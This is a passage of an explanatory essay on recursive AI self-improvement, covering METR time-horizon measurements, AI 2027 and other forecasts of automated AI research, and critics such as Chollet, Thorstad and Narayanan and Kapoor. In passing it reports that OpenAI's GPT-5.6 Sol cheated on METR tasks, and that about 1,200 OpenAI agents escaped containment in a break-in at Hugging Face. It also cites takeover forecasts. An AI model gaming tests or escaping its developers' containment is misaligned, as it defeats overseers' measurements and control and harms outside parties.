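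Better data may also explain much of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues this. They think that filtering low-quality text out of the training data gives a one-time gain, but that companies may be able to automate writing exercises for later training. A data shortage therefore seems less likely to stop AI from improving at programming than to limit its progress in fields where nobody can check its answers quickly.

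### Fast progress where answers are easy to check

An intelligence explosion might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful across the economy. The self-improvement loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could become superhuman at making training more efficient while remaining mediocre at work with no clear score.

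The contrast is already visible in 2026. On October 26, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. A computer checked the proof. The New York Times described the result in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, followed in November and was also found with AI.

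In the same month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. This test gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best publicly available AI still failed more than half of these jobs, although many of them would look modest next to a famous conjecture. Broad capabilities are behind, but they are also improving very quickly. The best score was only 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025).

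Software shows a similar gap between activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Writing code is only one step in making a product people want, so other steps may have become the bottleneck. AI companies could see the same pattern in their research if agents increase the number of experiments much more than the number of useful findings.

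Security research is another field where a computer can often confirm a discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026, both for widely used programs such as Firefox and in the main public databases. The rise was generally smaller for severe vulnerabilities, and databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly.

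Counts of scientific papers show even less change. According to *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), the number of AI papers on a large preprint server more than quadrupled in recent years, but no other large field grew nearly as much. These counts are weak evidence about what AI contributes to science, because they don't measure whether papers got better and the AI field was attracting many more people anyway.

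Uneven progress can also end an acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs no compute, training still takes half the original amount. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary acceleration before such a limit a "growth spurt". AI might start another spurt by learning to improve the second process.

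A narrow measure can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Ord's example is the time horizon, which would be infinite for a system that never failed at the kinds of task in METR's test, however long they were. Such a system would only have gone from very reliable to perfectly reliable at routine computer work, and could still be worse than people at learning something new.

### Chollet's and Thorstad's general objections

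Some critics think an intelligence explosion is implausible whatever the latest benchmarks show. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and set of problems, so nobody can increase it without limit by improving the brain alone. Chollet also argued that most human ability comes from language, tools and other people, that no individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and that any progress towards one has been the work of a whole civilisation.

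This is a good objection to the idea of a lone machine that rewrites its own code until it becomes all-powerful, but it is much weaker against what AI companies are doing now. Their agents have the company's code, chips, past results and human colleagues to draw on, and many agents can work together. The loop improves the output of a whole research organisation, which is where Chollet said progress comes from.

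Chollet's other main argument has held up better. Science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet Chollet judged that its progress had stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists grew exponentially. New discoveries get harder to make, and larger fields are harder to coordinate. The estimates of r and Trammell's ceiling concern these same two problems. Full automation would differ in that a discovery could directly increase the number of researchers, while a better microscope only helps the biologists who already exist.

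The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence, and that its supporters have not provided it. Thorstad notes that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow growth, and points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

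Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but Ord notes that a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and strength itself has grown exponentially. Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, so the shape of the curve alone doesn't show that intelligence resists growth.

Thorstad's demand for evidence was reasonable when the case for an intelligence explosion rested mostly on analogies. Researchers have since measured how much AI speeds up its own development, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled is hard to reconcile with the view that this feedback is negligible. METR also found no obvious bottleneck for the following year. But Thorstad wanted evidence that growth would keep accelerating until machines are vastly more intelligent than people, and one doubling at one company, mostly on tasks with checkable answers,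 falls far short of showing that.

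## How forecasters arrive at dates near 2030

Even a self-improvement loop strong enough to accelerate might not start until 2045, so premise 3 needs its own evidence. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion by about 2030 mostly get their dates by extending a trend in what AI can do. Some build the trend into a larger model of AI research. AI companies also publish their own target dates.

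Many of the best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has changed its dates several times since, including in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026). Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a simpler, eight-parameter version of the group's model. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other recent forecasts, including those of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

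| Who | When | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superintelligence (in a scenario) | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| Thomas Kwa | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI can replace all of an AI company's software engineers | Even odds by mid-2030 |
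| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | An AI takeover becomes possible | Within 6 to 12 months |

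The AI Futures Project defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as having arrived roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This bar is slightly lower than full automation of AI research, since people could still be better at some tasks.

### How METR measures time horizons

Most of these dates depend at least partly on METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because it is hard to tell from a benchmark score what an AI system can do in practice. Time horizons are based on how long tasks take a person, which is much easier to understand.

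METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays people with about five years' relevant experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

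Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If k is 1, the chance is 80% on tasks a quarter as long, so a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a 4-hour horizon at 80%.

The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is the time the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

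### Extending the trend

METR originally found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

Part of that change came from changing the tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. But on both sets, horizons have grown much faster since 2024 than before.

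In spring 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could finish tasks that take a person that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same source projected that horizons would reach a week by late 2026, and they did. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

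A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is about seven doublings from 16 hours. The table shows when the best models would reach 2,000 hours, starting either from 16 hours in spring 2026 or from a 40-hour week in September, when OpenAI released Astra.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours, spring 2026 | From 40 hours, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21 months: early 2028 | 17 months: early 2028 |
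| 4 months | 28 months: second half of 2028 | 23 months: second half of 2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months: mid-2030 | 40 months: around the start of 2030 |

So even a return to the old, slower trend would bring a one-year horizon by about 2030, which helps explain why so many forecasts fall around then. But nobody knows whether a one-year horizon is enough to automate AI research. If automation requires a horizon of ten working years instead, that adds 3.3 doublings. If AI also has to succeed 80% of the time, that adds another two doublings when k is 1. With both requirements and a seven-month doubling time, the date moves from mid-2030 to mid-2033.

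### How far the trend can be trusted

Errors in the horizons themselves have a fairly small effect on forecast dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That estimate could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

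Some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in those years was less impressive than it looked. But horizons kept doubling quickly after passing 30 minutes, so this doesn't explain the more recent growth.

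A more serious problem is that METR has few long tasks. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed humans on only five of them. The other times are estimates. METR eventually labeled anything above 16 hours unreliable.

Cheating makes the longest horizons still harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if runs in which it cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The difference is over 4.5 doublings, equivalent to a year and a half of progress.

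In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It also added tasks that require judgement, on which models did badly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

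METR has long warned that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work because they come with full instructions and a clear measure of success. The people it times are also new to the project, like freelancers or new hires, and an employee who knows the project would often be much faster. Agents also do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how often agents succeed at real tasks inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's. For the best models in September 2026, extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12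 minutes.

This is strong evidence that METR's horizons should not be read as the length of job one can hand to an AI, but it is weaker evidence about dates. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, they would be about 20 months behind. That would move a date in the second half of 2028 to around the middle of 2030. Naam's more important claim is that horizons on real work grow much more slowly, but the evidence for this covers only June to October, and researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved. The 80% threshold is also very demanding when tasks are messy, because if a fifth of them fail for reasons unrelated to their length, the 80% horizon falls to almost nothing.

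The gap between METR's tasks and real research tasks looks smaller at a 50% success rate than at higher ones. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them that would take a person two to four hours. So the 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, is probably a few hours for real research tasks, compared with about a week for METR's.

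### How AI 2027 gets to superintelligence

*AI 2027* tells a story about AI progress from 2025 to 2027, supported by calculations. Its authors first estimated when AI would be able to do all the coding at an AI company, partly by extending the time-horizon trend. They then estimated how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

In the scenario, automated coding lets researchers test their ideas much faster, but people still choose most of the experiments. AI then becomes better than the best people at choosing experiments too, so humans no longer slow the research, and the AI researchers go on to build superintelligence. To date each stage, the authors estimated how long people would need to complete it without AI's help, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. A stage that would take people four years takes less than ten months if AI makes research five times as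 fast, but two years if AI only doubles the pace. The scenario places every stage from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027.

The starting date depends mainly on the current doubling time, the horizon AI needs to do all coding, and whether the doublings get shorter. *AI 2027* assumes that they do, which brings the date forward a lot. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. After 40 months, the horizon would be infinite, though that need not mean superintelligence, as Ord's example of routine computer work showed.

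Because people disagree so much about the required horizon and the shape of the curve, the group switched its main measure in August 2026 to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the simplest version of the method subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in mid-2026, thought the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and expected AI to be able to replace all of a company's programmers at an uplift of about 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would give late 2027. This method involves less guesswork about the required level than time horizons do, but more about the current level, which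 depends largely on what programmers believe about their own speed.

In August, the group also accounted for the time it takes to train a new model with better methods, which made very fast jumps from automated coding to superintelligence less likely in its forecast.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The group's dates moved later and then earlier again. In January 2026, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had postponed autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and superintelligence to 2034. The authors objected to coverage of this kind. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, they had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027. When they published the scenario, Lifland's median for AI that could do all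 the coding was 2030. (A median is the date that a forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before as after.)

By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, they moved their medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including METR's new task set and the performance of newer models. Following new measurements, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which takes more than ten months off seven doublings. He also cut the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that takes off another six months.

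The largest revision came in November, days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then tried several ways of dating a superhuman AI researcher:

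- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Running their full model and keeping only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027.

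These results agree fairly well, but they are far from independent, since most of them use data from Anthropic or METR's assessment of it. The last method is the least convincing because its model gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance. Something in the model was probably wrong, and the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The result is also sensitive to what the simulations must match. When the forecasters added the requirement of a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date became later. They looked for the model's flaws but reached no strong conclusions.

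Cotra made a simpler calculation, in which the speed-up keeps compounding, and got superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. But he became only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, since a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. Superintelligence may therefore not arrive soon after AI research is automated.

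The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A modest restriction might not make much difference. In August 2026, OpenAI required researchers to use its Astra models only in more secure environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra fell by 59% the following week, but greater use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

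### How AI 2027's predictions have scored

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026, they found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%.

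At 65% of the scenario's pace, the climb to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario reaches the start of 2027 after about 21 months and the end of that year after about 32, and dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months. At 75%, the climb would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. Before counting any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay the climb somewhat.

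The predictions for 2026 had mixed results. The scenario's chapter on early 2026 accurately predicted the automation of coding. It then has China merge its AI projects into one national effort, but the authors had seen no sign of that by August. They also overestimated how much attention the public would give AI, according to the survey they had chosen. They overestimated the leading companies' overall security too, though they thought the protection of the models themselves might be closer to the prediction. But in November they calculated that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario.

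The authors chose the predictions, did the grading and decided how to combine very different measures. In February, averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, while averaging over categories gave 65%. Even so, getting three-quarters of the pace right is a good result for such a detailed forecast, and most of the scenario's errors so far have been about speed rather than direction. The later stages, in which AI does the research itself, are still untested.

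### Dates set by AI companies

OpenAI announced its targets in October 2025. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that Altman promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The Information remarked on how specific OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was about the dates. According to Fortune (2026), the 2028 system could set its own research questions, which the intern-level assistant doesn't have to do.

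OpenAI says it met the first target on time, but as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out, the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. Two months after announcing an intern that could handle tasks of a few days, OpenAI published the data in which agents failed more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Those failures can be consistent with OpenAI's claim, because a system that sometimes completes a three-day task fits the definition, though a manager would probably expect a human intern to succeed more often.

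Companies also have reasons to name early dates, because expecting to automate their own research soon makes them more attractive to investors and to the researchers they want to hire. Targets also differ from forecasts, since managers often set targets that they have only a moderate chance of meeting. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI might fail to meet its target.

Cotra reports that, in the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the quickest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Misleading investors in such a filing can have legal consequences, so the statement deserves more weight than a remark on a livestream. But companies also use these filings to list every risk they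 might later be blamed for leaving out.

The companies' dates still have some value because their staff see unreleased models and internal results. The AI Futures Project gives them a little weight because, if nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will happen. Some do expect it, but that is weaker evidence, since they could easily be too optimistic.

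### The record of past predictions

Early forecasts of this kind have a poor record. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before the end of the 20th century, but none did. Vinge's forecast range extends to 2030, so it could still prove correct.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known attempt to date the singularity from a trend. The trend has held up well, since by his count the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled more than 13 times since 2005. But to predict human-level AI in 2029 from the price of computing, Kurzweil also has to assume how much computing such a system needs and that people will know how to use it. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons must similarly assume what horizon amounts to an automated researcher.

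Kokotajlo has a better record than most forecasters. In 2021, before joining OpenAI, he published a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could have taken the forecast for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge. One good forecast also doesn't prove much when many people were making forecasts.

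People often suspect that forecasters predict what they hope to live to see. In 1993, the MIT researcher Pattie Maes listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would one day copy their minds into computers, and noticed that the predicted dates tended to fall around each colleague's 70th birthday. This became known as the Maes–Garreau law, according to which people place favourable predictions about future technology at about the latest date within their own lifetime.

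In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea on 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The dates did not cluster around the end of the forecasters' expected lives. Many fell well before it and many well after, so the pattern Maes noticed among her colleagues doesn't seem to hold for AI forecasts in general. The idea is even less useful for challenging forecasts of 2027 or 2030, because nearly everyone who makes one can expect to be alive then, whether they hope for the event or dread it.

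## Whether AI that builds AI is a new kind of technology

Arguments for the fourth premise, that the outcome could escape human control, often start from the idea that AI able to build better AI would be unlike any earlier technology. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) compares it to a 3D printer that prints a finer print head for itself without any outside technology. Clark writes that this class of technology "has never existed before", and thought in May 2026 that it could arrive within two years.

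### What would be new

Earlier technologies helped people invent things. Some argue that AI is different because it could replace human inventors and invent its own successor. That is a much stronger claim than saying AI contributes to its own improvement, which, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, one could say of almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Printing presses, for instance, have printed manuals on printing. The stronger claim requires AI to fully automate its own improvement, which it had not done by late 2026.

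Clark's printer comparison goes too far in one respect, because AI would take over only the design work. Anthropic says present trends point to an AI system that designs its own successor, but only "given enough compute". People and factories would still have to supply the chips, electricity and buildings.

### Earlier technologies that feed back into themselves

| Loop | Who chooses the improvements | What still needs people | What ends or slows it |
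|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools that make machine tools | Engineers | Design, set-up and assembly | Limits of materials and measurement |
| Chips used to design chips | Engineers, with software choosing some details | Design goals, factories, testing | Cost and physical limits |
| A compiler that compiles itself | The programmers who write its rules | Nothing while it runs | A second round changes nothing |
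| A nuclear chain reaction | Nobody, since nothing improves | Building and starting it | The fuel runs out or blows apart |
| Human culture | People | Everything | No end so far, but people learn slowly |
| AI research in late 2026 | People choose the problems, AI many of the experiments | Priorities and judging results | People's time, compute |
| Fully automated AI research | AI | Hardware and electricity | Harder ideas, compute, training time |

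Machine tools come closest to Clark's printer. Lathes cut the screws and spindles of other lathes, and for more than two centuries toolmakers have used one generation of machines to build a more accurate one. But a lathe does not help design a better lathe, whereas in automated AI research the AI would do the design work and depend on people for its physical parts.

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. Some compilers can translate their own code, so a compiler that produces faster programs can make itself faster. Doing this again gains nothing, because the faster compiler follows the same rules and produces the same program. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", compares this to a person who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year. The person's income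 rises to $100,500 and stays there, because none of the new income goes into more bonds.

Chips are harder to reconcile with the view that AI is a new kind of technology, because engineers cannot design a modern chip without computers, and AI now does some of the designing. Google has used AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges a chip's components, in four successive generations of its AI chips, according to Sequoia Capital's interview with its creators, *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*.

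Yudkowsky proposed testing the strength of such a loop by changing the product and asking how much the pace of improvement would change. He imagined Intel's engineers having to work with computers from ten years earlier, or receiving sealed computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that the time chips took to double in power, then 18 months, would change by only about a month. But if the engineers were software running on the chips, chips six doublings ahead would make their research 64 times as fast.

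A former Intel engineer named Jed disputed the guess in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Jed estimated that computers from ten years ahead would let Intel complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But Jed assumed they would not speed up the development of new manufacturing processes, which requires many physical experiments and determines how many transistors fit on a chip. So the loop may be very strong in chip design but much weaker in manufacturing, and the resulting chips depend on both.

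By the same test, AI's loop was already fairly strong in October 2026. If Anthropic's pace of progress on well-defined tasks had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, taking the AI away would slow the company by about 40%. With Tadepalli's lower figure of 44%, it would slow by about 22%. Either loss would be serious, but people would still sustain most of the progress.

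A nuclear chain reaction continues without human involvement once it has started. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. In a bomb, the reaction ends after about a millionth of a second because the explosion blows the fuel apart. The reaction is extremely destructive and faster than any AI research could be, but the process does not improve as it runs, since the last nucleus splits in the same way as the first.

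Human culture is the best precedent, because it improves the people who do the inventing. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) counts language and writing among earlier intelligence explosions. Language created what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls a "cultural ratchet", which lets knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it. Tim Tyler, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, argued that chips belong to this larger loop, because people all over the world use Intel's chips to make tools and software, some of which Intel's engineers then use. On this view, technology advances only because civilisation improves itself, and AI is just the newest part of that process.

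That is a fair description of AI so far. But culture has always depended on human brains, which have hardly changed in thousands of years, and raising and educating a researcher takes more than twenty years. Full automation would remove both limits from AI research.

### Differences of degree and of kind

People who think AI is a new kind of technology usually point to labour that companies can copy, a product that makes research decisions, speed, and the possibility that AI has aims of its own. Some of these features are newer than others.

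In February 2026, Dean Ball predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the effective workforces of leading AI companies would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems working around the clock. Chan and colleagues calculate that, under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Machines have multiplied human labour for centuries, so copying AI researchers differs in kind only once their number no longer depends on how many people are available to direct them. Even then, a company needs chips to run the copies, and Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once still applies.

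The core of the strong claim is that the product itself would make research decisions, which would be a difference of kind. Programs that automatically try many neural network designs and keep the best are partial precedents. People tell these programs which designs to try and what counts as better, whereas a fully automated researcher would decide both for itself. The change can still happen gradually. If the share of decisions that Anthropic's researchers leave to AI rises by a few percentage points a month, nobody could name the day on which the researchers stopped making the decisions.

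Speed is a difference of degree, but it may matter more for safety than some differences of kind. A government that takes two years to pass a law can respond to a technology that changes substantially every five years. If the same change takes two months, the law will be out of date long before it passes.

An AI system with aims its developers did not intend would be a new kind of tool, since a lathe or a compiler has no aims. It would be less new to the world because, as Evans and colleagues point out, a corporation or a state already acts as a single agent that no individual member can fully control. But those members are people, who can refuse orders, leave or talk to a journalist. Doing AI research or building its own successors is also neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI system to have unintended aims.

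### The case for treating AI as normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI needs a category of its own. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They object to treating AI like a separate species and see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

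Their main argument is that a technology has its effects when people use it, and people take a long time to learn how. Narayanan's example, from a July 2026 talk called *What will be left for us to work on?*, is the electrification of factories. Owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric power and leaving everything else as it was, which did not work. The benefits came when they rearranged whole factories around electricity, which took 40 years. Medicine has similar delays, since clinical trials for a new treatment often take 10 to 15 years, and a better way of training AI does not shorten them. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) likewise complain that some writers treat human-level AI less as a technology than as a philosopher's stone that will fix everything wrong with human institutions.

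Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious in their claims about self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI could improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. They also thought AI researchers were nowhere near building such AI. In the 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

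Narayanan still expects much less from self-improvement than most forecasters do, partly because the term covers very different achievements. One is for a company to have a model generate many small changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep those that work. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning a search for better settings of the kind that researchers automated years ago. Another would be for AI to replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. A company that had managed only the first could truthfully announce that its AI had built its own successor, yet still be very far from the second.

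In the talk, Narayanan also questions whether AI would leave people behind, arguing that human performance depends mainly on learning and tools and is rarely limited by biology. A visitor from the ancient world would find modern people superintelligent, although both have the same kind of brain. AI is also a tool, so better AI makes its users more capable, and the relevant comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. This is a good reason to doubt that people will become useless as soon as AI outperforms an unaided person. But people working with AI do better than AI alone only while they can add something, and if AI research were fully automated, there would be no task in that field that people do better.

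The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most eager users determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals are slow to adopt official AI tools, yet in one study 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. For self-improvement, the users who matter most are the AI companies, which face little regulation and know best how to use their own models. The group agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation will increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins, but argues that gradual change can still be very fast.

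The reply is convincing about AI companies, and the Hugging Face break-in supports it. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part, coordinating through a makeshift message board. OpenAI was only testing the agents, so the harm came before any customer had used them. Even if running 1,200 agents is already a form of use, as Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, such use can begin inside a company before anyone outside knows of it, which leaves institutions much less time than the factory example suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for medicine and the wider economy, where the delays do occur.

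The 2025 guide says that people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and that this does not even seem particularly hard. In the July 2026 break-in, a leading AI company failed to control its models in an environment it had built to contain them. Narayanan also gives a political answer, that people should refuse to let AI own and run companies because the resulting world would be dystopian whatever the AI's aims.

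### Whose self, and how many minds

The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is misleading, because a model helps a company train a different model. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the word refers to. Every step the company automates needs some signal, such as a test score, to replace human judgement. Salvaggio compares a completely closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. Agents with the same training tend to settle on the same tasks and ideas, and they need varied input from outside to avoid this.

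Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and the people who had worked on the same questions graded them. The agents could handle the engineering but did very badly at the research. They made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had obviously failed.

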